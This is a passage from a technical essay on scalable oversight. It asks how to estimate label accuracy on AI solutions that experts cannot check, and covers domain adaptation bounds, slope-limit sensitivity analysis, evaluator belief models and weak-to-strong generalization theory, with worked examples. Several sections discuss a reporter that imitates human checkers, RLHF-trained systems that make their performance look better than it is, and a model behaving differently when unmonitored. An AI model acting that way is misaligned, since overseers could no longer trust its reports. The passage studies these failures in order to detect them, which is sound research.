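Ben-David and Urner later considered stronger assumptions, under which the source and target are closely related and some rule in a small family labels the target perfectly. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even then, the total number of cases a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows. It also describes settings in which most of the cases a learner needs can be unlabeled ones from the target. So unlabeled hard solutions can be useful, but only if we assume enough about how they relate to the easy ones.

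These theorems describe worst cases, so they don't show that learning from easy cases usually fails on hard ones. They do rule out a guarantee from the algorithm alone, so any guarantee also needs an assumption. Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, and they suggest that a good assumption should be one that an expert in the subject can judge, that mathematicians can state precisely, and that is strong enough to support a guarantee. In 2010, their impression was that very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements.

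### Reporting the truth or imitating the checker

A correction can also be a large AI model that we train on the trusted labels and then use to label everything else. The model's internal representations might distinguish correct hard solutions from incorrect ones better than the experts can. The problem then becomes training the model to output this information.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the picture looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To predict such a picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering.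 Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training an extra part, called the reporter, that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can give reliable answers only for simple scenes, so they would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers truthfully about complicated ones.

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The "direct translator" turns what the system has inferred into an answer, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. People reach the right conclusion in the simple scenes, so both reporters give the same answers there.

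The same applies to the mathematics solutions. Let t(x) be the truth about a solution and h(x) the verdict an expert would reach. We have trusted labels only where h(x) = t(x), so a model that outputs t(x) and a model that outputs h(x) both match all 500 trusted labels. Suppose the experts would approve 2,400 of the hard solutions if we made them decide, although only 1,000 are right. The first model would approve 1,000 and the second 2,400, but the trusted labels don't rule out either model.

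Mistakes in the trusted labels make this worse. If 5 of the 500 expert verdicts are wrong, the imitator still matches all 500 while the truthful model matches 495, so training that rewards agreement with the labels favors the imitator. This is another reason to leave doubtful cases near the boundary out of the trusted subset.

Training doesn't pick at random among the models that fit the labels. It may favor the truthful one, which Christiano and colleagues find plausible at first sight. The system already represents what is happening in the vault, so translating that into an answer could be simpler than modeling how people reason. Penalizing complicated reporters could strengthen this tendency. But they argue that translation may become more complicated as the system's model of the world grows, while imitating a person stays about equally hard. Imitation could then be simpler for a large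 enough system.

They are more hopeful about penalizing computation. An imitator has to work out what a human would conclude, while a translator can reuse work the system has already done. The penalty could therefore favor the translator if the training questions require enough difficult reasoning, though they don't know how to guarantee this.

Another idea is to penalize reporters that rely on the system's final prediction of the video, since a truthful reporter should need only the earlier steps about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber first tampers with the camera and later decides whether to steal the diamond. The tampering settles what people will believe before the robber decides, so an imitator could answer even earlier than a truthful reporter.

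The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up on proposed solutions, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. An imitator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that these penalties don't guarantee truthful reports, but not that ordinary training usually produces an imitator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would find the truthful reporter or the imitator.

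The reply still adds something that the labels don't contain. Both models predict the trusted labels equally well, so by Bayes' rule

Pr(truthful | labels) / Pr(imitator | labels) = Pr(truthful) / Pr(imitator).

If we thought before seeing the labels that training was three times as likely to produce the truthful model as the other model, we should still think so afterwards. A million more labels for easy solutions wouldn't change the ratio, provided both models fit them all. The reply therefore rests on an extrapolation assumption about the training method, much like the earlier assumption that graders have a constant error rate. It may well be true, and it has the advantage that we can study training methods directly, by running them on hard cases whose answers we know but keep out of the training data.

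## Assuming that label accuracy changes gradually with difficulty

Based on the trusted labels alone, the graders' accuracy on the hard solutions could be anything from 0% to 100%, so narrowing that range requires an assumption. An obvious one is that accuracy doesn't differ much between solutions of similar difficulty. Stronger versions of this assumption give narrower ranges.

To compare them, we need to know how accuracy varies among the checkable solutions. Suppose again that difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the checks stop at 0.7. The weak labels are 94% accurate on the easiest solutions, and their accuracy falls linearly to 90% at 0.7, so the average is still 92%. We treat this line as known exactly, except where we discuss sampling error.

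### From one error rate to a limit on slope

The strongest assumption is that the weak labels are as accurate on hard solutions as on checkable ones, which gives 92% for both. This looks odd here because accuracy has already fallen to 90% by difficulty 0.7, so it would have to start rising again just where the checks stop.

We could instead extend a fitted curve. With a(d) for the accuracy at difficulty d, the straight line is

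a(d) = 0.94 − 0.057d.

The extended line reaches 88.3% at d = 1 and averages 89.1% over the hard solutions, which makes the estimated accuracy over the whole pool 91.1%. These figures depend on the assumption that accuracy continues to follow the line. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) gives two simulated datasets that a straight line fits about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30. Extending the line beyond the data works in the first, where the true relationship is linear, but is misleading in the second, where it isn't.

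An analyst can also make this kind of assumption without noticing. Pfister and Bühlmann point out that methods based on decision trees predict a constant value outside the data. In our example, such a method would predict about 90% for every hard solution.

Even if the line continues to the hard solutions, 500 trusted labels give only an imprecise estimate of accuracy there. The margin of error is 2.4 points for average accuracy on the checkable solutions but about 6.3 points for the hard ones, because an error in the slope causes a larger error in the estimate further from the data.

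A weaker assumption limits how fast accuracy can change but not the shape of the curve. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition:

|a(d) − a(d′)| ≤ L · |d − d′|.

If the constant L is 1, accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points over any 0.1 of difficulty. The nearest checkable solutions have a difficulty of 0.7 and an accuracy of 90%, so for a hard solution

0.90 − L(d − 0.7) ≤ a(d) ≤ 0.90 + L(d − 0.7),

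and accuracy must also stay between 0 and 1. The hard solutions lie 0.15 beyond the boundary on average, so their average accuracy is at least 0.90 − 0.15L, or 75% when L = 1. The upper limit is 98.3%, because accuracy can't go above 100%. Over the pool, this gives a range of 86.9% to 93.9%.

We could instead assume only that accuracy never rises with difficulty (monotonicity). Accuracy is then at most 90% on hard solutions and at most 91.4% over the pool. Monotonicity doesn't raise the lower limit, because it doesn't restrict how fast accuracy can fall.

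| Assumption | Accuracy on hard solutions | Accuracy over the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy everywhere | 92% | 92% |
| The straight line continues | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| L = 1, and accuracy never rises | 75% to 90% | 86.9% to 91.4% |
| L = 1 | 75% to 98.3% | 86.9% to 93.9% |
| Accuracy never rises | 0% to 90% | 64.4% to 91.4% |
| None | 0% to 100% | 64.4% to 94.4% |

The assumption that labels get less accurate as problems get harder can fail. Graders who can't follow a very hard solution might mark it wrong by default. If the AI model rarely solves such problems, most of those marks will be right, and accuracy will rise with difficulty.

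These ranges are for the accuracy of the labels. The share of hard solutions that are right is less certain. With L = 1, up to 750 of the 3,000 weak labels could be wrong. If the graders wrongly approved 750 solutions, only 1,650 of the 3,000 would be right, or 55%. If all 600 of their rejections were mistakes and they made no others, all 3,000 would be right.

A limit on slope also isn't enough to determine which labels to change. It can still give some support for using the weak labels. With L = 1, accuracy is at least 60% at every difficulty, so keeping all the weak labels at any level is better than reversing them all.

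### Raising L until the conclusion fails

Nobody knows the true L. We can avoid choosing a value by asking how large L would have to be before a particular conclusion could be false. This is the conclusion's breakdown value. For the claim that the weak labels on hard solutions are, on average, better than coin flips, it is where

0.90 − 0.15L = 0.50, so L ≈ 2.67.

That is about 47 times the slope among the checkable solutions. Other conclusions fail at smaller values of L. At L = 1.33, the labels on the hardest solutions could be no better than coin flips. The claim that accuracy over the pool is at least 90% requires at least 85.3% accuracy on hard solutions, and it fails once L exceeds about 0.31. Someone who thinks L is probably below 1 should therefore accept the first claim but not the 90% claim.

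Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, develop this idea into a statistical method for estimating treatment effects. They separate the people who had a reasonable chance of either receiving or not receiving the treatment from everyone else. For the first group, they calculate an ordinary confidence interval. For the second, they calculate an interval that has the stated coverage for every outcome curve with a slope of at most L. They widen both intervals to keep the overall error rate at the stated level, then add their endpoints to get an interval for everyone. They then raise L until the conclusion fails.

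The worst-case interval relies most on the data nearest the gap. Using data from further away reduces random error but allows more bias, and the method balances the two to make the interval as short as possible. Ma and colleagues found that an earlier method, which applied the worst-case calculation to everyone, gave much wider intervals than necessary.

They also suggest a way to judge whether a given L is large. They fit a model to the well-supported data and calculate the slope between each pair of cases. They then find a high percentile of each case's slopes and use the largest of these values as a benchmark for L. In one simulation, going from the 80th to the 95th percentile raised L from about 5 to about 14, and the larger values gave more reliable intervals.

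A more realistic test used data from a randomized trial in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people bonuses for finding work. In a sample of 539 people, the randomized comparison gave an effect of −0.2 on the logarithm of time unemployed. Ma and colleagues then resampled the data so that people with extreme predicted effects had as little as a 0.5% chance of appearing in the treated group. Trimming, the standard practice of leaving such people out, gave intervals that missed the true effect as the gap grew. With L set at the 95th percentile, the new method's worst-case interval covered the missing group's contribution in all 100 runs at every gap size tested.

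This is good evidence that the method works when its assumption holds. But the researchers chose where to put the gap, so there was no particular reason for outcomes to change abruptly at its edge. The chance of treatment was also small rather than zero.

The position of a gap matters as well as its size. If the uncheckable solutions had difficulties between 0.35 and 0.65, there would be checkable solutions on both sides, and the average distance to the nearest one would be 0.075, half of what it is now. In another simulation, Ma and colleagues compared collecting data in the middle of the range with collecting it at the two ends. With L at about 4.3, the remaining worst-case interval was 4.5 times as long when they filled the middle and left the ends empty. Solutions that are too hard to check are at an end of the range, which is the worse place for a gap.

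### What the bounds look like on other data

Difficulty may depend on many features instead of one score. Khan and colleagues give a formula for this case. For an uncheckable case i, the lower limit is

max over checked cases j of [â(xⱼ) − L · distance(xᵢ, xⱼ)],

where â is the accuracy estimated from the checked cases. The upper limit replaces the minus sign with a plus and takes the smallest value. Other uncheckable cases never tighten these limits, because reaching a checked case through an uncheckable one can't be shorter than going directly. A computer can therefore calculate the limits quickly even for large datasets. However, the formula treats â as correct, and Ma and colleagues object that the guarantee weakens when the model fits imperfectly.

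Khan and colleagues tried the method on a public yeast dataset with eight features that each run from 0 to 1. They used it to test a decision rule with data from a second rule that never took some of the first rule's actions. With samples of 1,000, the fitted model's slope never exceeded 2, so a limit of L = 2 seemed acceptable. With samples of 10,000, the slope stayed within that limit only about 11% of the time. A value of L can therefore look reasonable only because there isn't enough data to rule it out.

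L = 5 was consistent with the data at every sample size, but it lets the expected outcome go from 0 to 1 when a single feature changes by 0.2. A smoothness assumption weak enough to be believable may therefore do little to constrain the expected outcome for any case that isn't very close to a checked one.

In medicine, even modest values of L can overturn a result. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that change each person's actual exposure by some rule, such as reducing it by 20%. The paper applies its method to pesticide exposure and later high blood pressure among 259 mothers in California. Exposures to different pesticides tend to go together, so reducing one alone quickly produces combinations that nobody in the data had. For neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, a 5% reduction put a quarter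 of the women outside the supported region, and a 20% reduction put nearly half outside it.

The standard method found a protective effect for every reduction up to 20%. Koo and colleagues allowed the probability of high blood pressure to change by up to 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of distance from the data. Their intervals then ruled out zero effect only for reductions below 5%. The standard method's estimates of benefit seemed more precise for larger reductions, even though those estimates relied more on extrapolation.

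The paper takes the 15 points from slopes within the data, but describes this figure as a "benchmark rather than an estimate" because it can't be used to verify what happens elsewhere. In simulations where L was set too low, average coverage was still 97% at half the correct value, above the intended 95%, but fell to 93% at a quarter of it.

Pfister and Bühlmann take the limits from the data by assuming that the slope outside the data stays between the shallowest and steepest slopes inside it. In our example, the slope is −0.057 throughout the checkable solutions, so this assumption gives exactly 89.1% for the hard ones. If the slope varied, the assumption would give a range.

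They also allow the same assumption about higher derivatives, and the choice of derivative can change the answer. Suppose accuracy instead followed the curve 0.94 − 0.082d², which also starts at 94% and reaches 90% at 0.7. Its slope among the checkable solutions runs from 0 to −0.114, and limiting the slope to that range puts average accuracy on the hard solutions between 88.3% and 90%. But if the curve continues, their average accuracy is 88.0%, just below that range. Limiting the second derivative, which is constant here, gives exactly 88.0%. Either way, the analyst assumes that "nothing unexpected happens" to the chosen derivative beyond the data.

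### What the checkable cases can't test

The checkable solutions can show that L is too small, as they did for the yeast data, but not that it is large enough. Koo and colleagues explain that their limits require smoothness between each unsupported case and the supported case used to bound it, and the data can't be used to check this.

A slope of 0.057 up to difficulty 0.7 is consistent with any slope after that. Accuracy could follow the same line until 0.7 and then fall steadily to 10% at d = 1, which would give an average of 50% on the hard solutions. A benchmark from easy cases is therefore useful for judging how unusual a given L would be among easy cases, but it doesn't limit the slope on hard ones.

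The meaning of L also depends on how we measure distance. Suppose another researcher's difficulty score matches ours up to 0.7 but spreads the hard solutions over three times the distance, from 0.7 to 1.6. Both scores put the solutions in the same order and fit the trusted labels equally well, so we can't use those labels to choose between them. But with L = 1, the lower limit for hard solutions is 75% on our score and 45% on the other. Monotonicity doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the order.

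With several features, we also have to decide which differences matter. Koo and colleagues measure distance in standard deviations, while Khan and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the subject to choose the features and the distance measure. If grading accuracy depends on whether a proof uses an unfamiliar technique, two proofs of similar length and topic may be close on every recorded feature but differ greatly in how accurately they are graded.

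The most serious problem is that accuracy may change abruptly at the boundary. The checks stop at 0.7 because experts can no longer judge the solutions, and the arguments that are too hard for them may also mislead the graders. The AI model might also reach the limit of its ability near that difficulty, so that more of its solutions are wrong while the graders still approve 80% of them. If the weak labels come from a model that behaves differently when nobody can check it, their accuracy could fall at exactly this point.

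Human graders are less skilled than the experts, so they probably lose track of the arguments well before 0.7. If losing track caused a sudden fall in accuracy, we should already see it among the checkable solutions. This makes a jump from that cause less likely, but it isn't evidence against a jump caused by a change in the AI model's solutions.

No finite L allows a discontinuous jump in accuracy. With 10,000 solutions spread evenly, neighbors are about 0.0001 apart, so for accuracy to fall 30 points between two of them, L would have to be about 3,000. A limit that loose barely narrows the worst-case range.

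It is better to allow for a jump separately. If J is the largest sudden fall we are prepared to consider at the boundary, average accuracy on the hard solutions is at least

0.90 − J − 0.15L,

as long as accuracy stays above zero. With L = 1, a jump of 25 points is enough to bring the lower limit down to 50%. Without any jump, L would have to reach 2.67. So a report that gives only the breakdown value for L makes the conclusion seem safer than it is, and it should give the breakdown value for J as well.

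The starting figure of 90% may also be too high, because experts can share the graders' mistakes near the boundary. If true accuracy at 0.7 is 80%, the lower limit falls by another 10 points.

### Modeling the evaluator's mistakes

Instead of assuming that accuracy changes gradually, we could assume that we know how evaluators make mistakes. Suppose psychologists have studied the graders and concluded that, on hard problems, they approve 95% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones. They approved 80% of the hard solutions, so the error-rate formula from the previous section gives the share that are right:

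p = (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) ≈ 0.57.

This requires no trusted labels for hard solutions, and it would still work if accuracy jumped at 0.7. But the result depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the graders approve 50% of wrong solutions, p is 67%; if they approve 70%, p is 40%. If they approve right and wrong solutions equally often, the formula gives 0/0, because their marks contain no information about which solutions are right.

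A similar idea applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system to behave in ways that people rate highly. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider evaluators who see only part of what the system did. They prove that, under certain conditions, training then produces systems that make their performance look better than it is, justify their behavior excessively to impress the evaluators, or both.

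If we knew what the evaluators couldn't see and took it into account, the ratings would in some cases determine how good each course of action is, up to a constant added to every score. This constant doesn't affect which course of action is best. In other realistic cases, several different sets of scores would fit the ratings equally well, however many ratings we collected.

Lang and Forré (2025) extend this approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The earlier model represents an evaluator's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which they consider unrealistic. In an experiment they describe, evaluators watching a video sometimes gave a simulated hand good ratings because they thought it had grasped the ball, when the hand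 was only in front of the ball. If we know what the evaluators believed, we can treat their ratings as approval of grasping and train the robot to grasp the ball.

The method assumes that the value of a behavior is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. A rating is the same sum, but with the features that the evaluator believes are present:

true value = Σₖ (true amount of feature k) · rₖ

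rating = Σₖ (believed amount of feature k) · rₖ.

We know the ratings and want to find the values rₖ. Suppose a grader cares about two features of a solution, whether it is correct and whether it is clear. On easy problems, she can judge both. She gives 10 points to a correct, clear solution and 8 to a correct but unclear one, so correctness is worth 8 points to her and clarity 2.

On hard problems, she assumes that any clear solution is correct and gives it 10 points. If we took that rating at face value, we would teach the AI model that a clear but wrong solution is worth 10 points. The belief model correctly gives that solution 2 points.

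If we had ratings only for hard solutions, we would know that correctness and clarity are worth 10 points together but not how much each is worth, because we could add any amount to one and subtract it from the other without changing the ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity always consists of the differences in true value produced by changes to the rₖ that leave every rating the same.

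The ambiguity disappears if we can write the true features of every possible behavior as a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about behaviors she rated. Here, a clear but wrong solution has the features of a correct and clear one minus those of a correct but unclear one, so its value is 10 − 8 = 2. So ratings on easy problems can be enough to work out what the evaluator values on hard ones, if her values stay the same and the belief model is right.

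But this gives us only the grader's values. To score one of the 3,000 hard solutions, we still need to know whether it is correct, and the method assumes we already know the true features of each behavior. Lang and Forré suggest that we might get these features from an AI model's internal representations, but we would then again have to tell a truthful reporter from an imitator.

A belief model can also fit the ratings without being right. Lang and Forré point out that one can always build a perfectly fitting model with a single feature called "goodness", but using it requires already knowing how good every behavior is. They don't require knowing the evaluator's exact beliefs, because a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the exact one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. This part of their work is theoretical, and they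 leave practical tests to future research.

A belief model has an advantage over a limit on slope because we can partly test it even on uncheckable cases. We can ask graders whether they think a hard solution is correct and why, then compare their answers with the model's predictions. This would test the model's account of what graders believe, but not how often those beliefs are true.

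## Assuming that uncheckable cases have checkable neighbours

A limit on slope restricts how quickly accuracy can change with difficulty. We could instead compare solutions by their content. A hard solution may resemble some easier ones so closely that a model which judges those correctly will judge it correctly too. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. (This is a different Lang from the one who worked on evaluators' beliefs.) They study weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model, the student, learns from the labels of a less capable supervisor. They ask, among other things, how accurate the student will be on cases that the supervisor didn't label.

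Lang and colleagues divide the cases into a covered set S, which has labels, and an uncovered set T, which has none. They note that the sets don't overlap, which rules out importance weighting. The errors in the labels on S may follow any pattern, because the supervisor could be a crude rule that makes the same mistake every time it sees the same case.

In our example, S is the 7,000 checkable solutions and T is the 3,000 hard ones. We train the student on the graders' marks for S and set aside their marks for T. The theorem requires separate error rates for the marks on right and wrong solutions in S, and both rates must be above zero and below one half. From the 500 trusted labels, we estimate these rates as 2.6% for right solutions and 25% for wrong ones.

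### Neighbors, robustness and expansion

The neighborhood N(x) of a case x is the set of cases that we choose to count as close to it. The only requirement is that if x is a neighbor of x′, then x′ is also a neighbor of x. If x is a text, N(x) could contain the paraphrases of x, or every text whose internal representation in some model is within a fixed distance of x's.

The student f is robust at x if it gives x and all of x's neighbors the same label:

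r(f, x) = Pr(f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ ∈ N(x)) = 0.

Expansion measures how well the neighborhoods connect T to S. With expansion c, any group U that makes up more than a share q of the uncovered cases has neighbors that make up more than c times that share of the covered ones:

Pr(N(U) | S) > c · Pr(U | T) whenever Pr(U | T) > q.

If c is 0.8, the neighbors of a group containing 10% of the uncovered cases make up more than 8% of the covered cases. Groups smaller than q may have no covered neighbors.

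The theorem treats right and wrong solutions separately, so a neighbor counts towards expansion only if it has the same true label. It requires expansion from T to the covered cases with correct labels, and also from T to those with incorrect labels. Only groups that some possible student would get all wrong, or all right, while being robust on them need to expand.

Wider neighborhoods improve expansion but make it harder for a student to be robust. If every case is a neighbor of every other, expansion is excellent, but only a student that gives every case the same label is robust. At the other extreme, where each case's only neighbor is itself, every student is robust, but expansion is zero because S and T share no cases. A useful neighborhood must be wide enough to reach from T into S but narrow enough that neighbors nearly always have the same true label.

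### The bound and why it holds

Within one class, let α be the share of covered labels that are wrong and D the share of covered cases where the student disagrees with the label. Let ρ be the share of uncovered cases where the student isn't robust. The theorem says that if

D + ρ < c(1 − q − α),

then the student's error on the uncovered cases is at most

(1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · ρ + max(q, (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))).

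The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the student is robust but wrong on a share u of the uncovered cases, and robust and right on a share v, so that u + v = 1 − ρ.

1. The cases it gets wrong have neighbors among at least a share c·u of the correctly labeled covered cases. The student gives those neighbors the same wrong answer, so it contradicts their labels.
2. The cases it gets right have neighbors among at least a share c·v of the incorrectly labeled covered cases. The student gives those neighbors the right answer, so it contradicts their labels too.
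3. Correct labels make up 1 − α of the covered cases and incorrect ones make up α, so D ≥ c(1 − α)u + cαv.
4. We can measure D, so this limits u. Substituting v = 1 − ρ − u, solving for u and counting every non-robust case as a mistake gives the bound.

The bound never falls below q because, if u is below q, the cases in step 1 may have no covered neighbours. The precondition rules out a student that is wrong on nearly all of T and so has too few right answers for step 2.

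Suppose 10% of the covered labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 12% of them, it isn't robust on 2% of the uncovered cases, and q is 0.01. If c is 0.8, the bound is

1.125 × 0.02 + (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.0225 + 0.0625 = 0.085,

or an error of at most 8.5%. A much higher error would contradict the measured disagreement. If the student were robust but wrong on 20% of the uncovered cases, it would have to disagree with at least 20.6% of the covered labels, not 12%.

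The bound gets worse quickly as expansion falls. Lang and colleagues also prove a looser bound, ρ + max(q, D/(c(1 − α))), that needs expansion only to the correctly labeled cases.

| Expansion c | Bound from the theorem | Looser bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.5% | 18.7% |
| 0.6 | 14.8% | 24.2% |
| 0.4 | 27.3% | 35.3% |
| 0.25 | 49.8% | 55.3% |
| 0.15 | none, because the precondition fails | 90.9% |

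The precondition requires c to be above about 0.157 here, but the theorem isn't useful when c is below about 0.25, because it then allows an error above 50%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Under these assumptions, a student that is robust on 98% of the uncovered cases can't reproduce the graders' mistakes. With c at 0.8, it has to contradict nearly 8% of the covered labels it was trained on. A student flexible enough to memorize every mistake would have to treat many neighboring cases differently, so it would fail the robustness requirement.

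The guarantee is weaker for wrong solutions than for right ones, because the graders miss a quarter of the wrong ones. Approving a wrong solution is probably also a more serious mistake than rejecting a right one. If c, q and ρ stay at 0.8, 0.01 and 0.02, and the student's disagreement in each class is two percentage points above the label error, the bound is 5.4% for right solutions and 20.5% for wrong ones.

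The theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility results of Ben-David and colleagues. In one of the two worlds in their example, every uncovered point has the opposite true label from the covered points beside it. No uncovered point has a close covered neighbor with the same true label, so expansion is zero. Assuming expansion therefore excludes that world, but we can't confirm from the labels that excluding it is justified.

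When Lang and colleagues adapt an earlier bound for self-training to this problem, it applies only if at least two thirds of the cases have labels. Their own theorem has no such minimum. They also extend it to students that give most cases the same label as most, rather than all, of their neighbors. This extension requires a stricter form of expansion, which must still hold when we ignore a small fraction of the links between neighbors.

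### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The supervisor was a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The rule labeled only 6% of the reviews. Among these, it mislabeled 11% of the negative reviews and 33% of the positive ones.

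The student was a linear classifier. Its input came from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The neighbors of a review were its paraphrases. To connect uncovered reviews with covered ones, the researchers had a language model paraphrase reviews without either keyword, then had GPT-4 put a keyword back in.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
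|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labeled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to incorrectly labeled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Disagreement with the rule on covered reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on error for uncovered reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Highest actual error in five training runs | 16% | 29% |

Both errors were within the bounds, and both bounds were better than guessing. Averaged over the runs, the student, trained on the two-word rule, was 81.8% accurate on all the reviews, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

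The student's representation was essential. A classifier whose only input was which words a review contained reproduced the rule exactly on covered reviews and labelled every uncovered review negative, so it was 50.1% accurate overall.

The theory also bounds the student's error on covered reviews. Comparing this bound with the rule's error can indicate whether the student will improve on the rule's labels, and it did so correctly for both negative and positive reviews. For negative reviews, the bound was 5%, below the rule's error of 11%, and the student's highest error was 4%. For positive reviews, the bound was 37%, above the rule's error of 33%, and the student did slightly worse than the rule, at 35%.

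The figures are not strict guarantees, however. The calculations set ρ to zero, ignoring the reviews where the student isn't robust. For negative reviews, the published numbers satisfy the precondition only if ρ is no more than about 2%. The expansion values are also the lowest found in five training runs. Another student could have a lower value, and Lang and colleagues know of no practical way to find the student with the lowest.

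### Missing keywords are not hard cases

The uncovered reviews lacked a keyword, but they weren't harder to judge. In one example, a reviewer calls watching a film "an incredible burden". Deleting "incredible" moves the review from covered to uncovered, but a reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film. The experiment therefore shows that a student trained on reviews with a keyword can judge similar reviews without one, but it doesn't test whether a student trained on cases people understand can judge cases they don't.

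Paraphrases can't play the same role for uncheckable solutions. If we knew that a hard solution was equivalent to an easier one, we could check the easier one and learn whether both were right, so the hard solution would be checkable after all. For solutions that are really uncheckable, we have to use neighbors that people can't confirm one pair at a time, such as solutions that are close in the student's internal representation, and assume that close solutions are usually both right or both wrong.

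The other problem is that checking expansion requires true labels for uncovered cases. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate expansion, but the sample must include true labels from both sets. In the film-review experiment, a classifier trained on true labels removed paraphrases that changed the true label. The estimate of c also divides by the share of uncovered cases that fall in a particular group. One such group is the cases where the student is robust but wrong, so calculating its share means measuring most of the error that the theorem is supposed to bound.

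This means we can't run the same check on the 3,000 hard solutions, though the experiment still serves its purpose, which was to give evidence that expansion occurs in real data. We can estimate α and D from the trusted subset, and ρ by comparing the student's answers on hard solutions with its answers on their neighbors, but we can't estimate c.

We can still calculate how large c would have to be, as we did for the slope limit. With the earlier numbers, c must be at least about 0.74 for the error to be at most 10%. The four values measured on film reviews ranged from 0.16 to 0.98, so even on an easy task we have little reason to expect any particular value.

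### Cases with both easy and hard patterns

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) offers an account of which features of the data let a student go beyond its supervisor, which the more abstract idea of expansion doesn't explain. Some cases contain an easy pattern that the supervisor can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to accurately label the cases that contain both. The student can then learn from those cases which label the hard pattern indicates, and use it on cases that contain only the hard pattern.

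For example, suppose a solution uses an advanced technique to solve an equation. The graders can't follow the technique, but they can substitute the answer into the equation and see whether it works. With enough solutions like this, a student could learn to recognize when the technique is used correctly. The student could then judge proofs that use the technique but don't end in an answer the graders can check.

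Shin and colleagues call the share of cases with both patterns the "overlap density". This is unrelated to support overlap (positivity). Their basic model assumes that the supervisor's labels depend only on the easy features and are far less accurate on cases that have only the hard pattern. The amount of useful data for learning the hard pattern is therefore the number of cases with both patterns, not the size of the pool. A million solutions with only the hard pattern would add little, because their labels are too unreliable.

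They describe three stages in a simulation as the share of cases with both the easy and hard patterns grows. When very few cases have both, the student may not learn the hard pattern and can get worse at the easy one. As the share grows, the student improves dramatically, and it eventually performs almost as well as a model trained on true labels. They also prove a bound that uses expansion from the correctly labeled cases with both patterns to the mislabeled cases with only the hard pattern.

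Shin and colleagues propose a method for finding cases that contain both easy and hard patterns without using true labels. The supervisor is usually less confident on cases with only hard patterns, so the method first sets aside the low-confidence cases as the hard-only group. From the rest, it picks the cases whose representations are most similar to that group. In experiments with language models and rule-based labels, they report that weak-to-strong gains rose with overlap density, the share of cases that contain both patterns.

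Unlike the expansion check, this method could be run on the 10,000 solutions. If it found no checkable solutions that resembled the hard ones, we would have a good reason not to extend the correction. But finding some wouldn't show that the hard pattern means the same thing in both groups. The method also assumes the supervisor has low confidence when it lacks the right features, so a grader who is confidently wrong about a hard solution would put it in the wrong group.

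*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) goes further and proves that ordinary training can learn the hard pattern in a simplified setting. Each artificial image has two patches containing signals related to the label, each easy or hard, and a third containing random noise. Hard signals can appear with a plus or minus sign that is unrelated to the label, so the supervisor, a linear network, can't use them and does no better than chance on images with only hard signals. The student has an extra layer that lets it respond to both signs.

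The proof needs images with both kinds of signal to be sufficiently common relative to hard-only images. Given that, the result depends on how many images the student trains on:

- With too few, the student memorizes the noise and stays about as inaccurate as its supervisor.
- With more, it still fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but also learns the hard signals and becomes accurate on new images.
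- With many more, it learns the signals before it memorizes the wrong labels. At that point it gives the true label even for training images that the supervisor mislabeled.

In a simulation where 30% of the images were hard-only, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate, almost exactly the accuracy expected from guessing on those images and getting the rest right. With 75 training images, the student was about as accurate as the supervisor. With 2,000 it did better, and with 20,000 it was nearly perfect early in training but got worse as training continued.

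In a less artificial test, the model saw pairs of handwritten digits that were either both odd or both even and had to say which. Oh and colleagues made the digits 4 to 9 hard signals by dimming them to 2% of their brightness. The supervisor was about 86% accurate. The student averaged 84.6% with 500 training images, 88.5% with 1,500 and 86.6% with 2,500. Its accuracy rose and then fell, as predicted, but the gains were small and varied considerably between runs.

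The decline with longer training is a particular problem for uncheckable cases. Oh and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that wrongly labeled hard-only images eventually dominate training and make the student forget the signals it has learned. If so, longer training may mostly damage the student's judgment of hard cases, and we might not be able to tell when to stop from its accuracy on checkable solutions.

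### Theory from 2026

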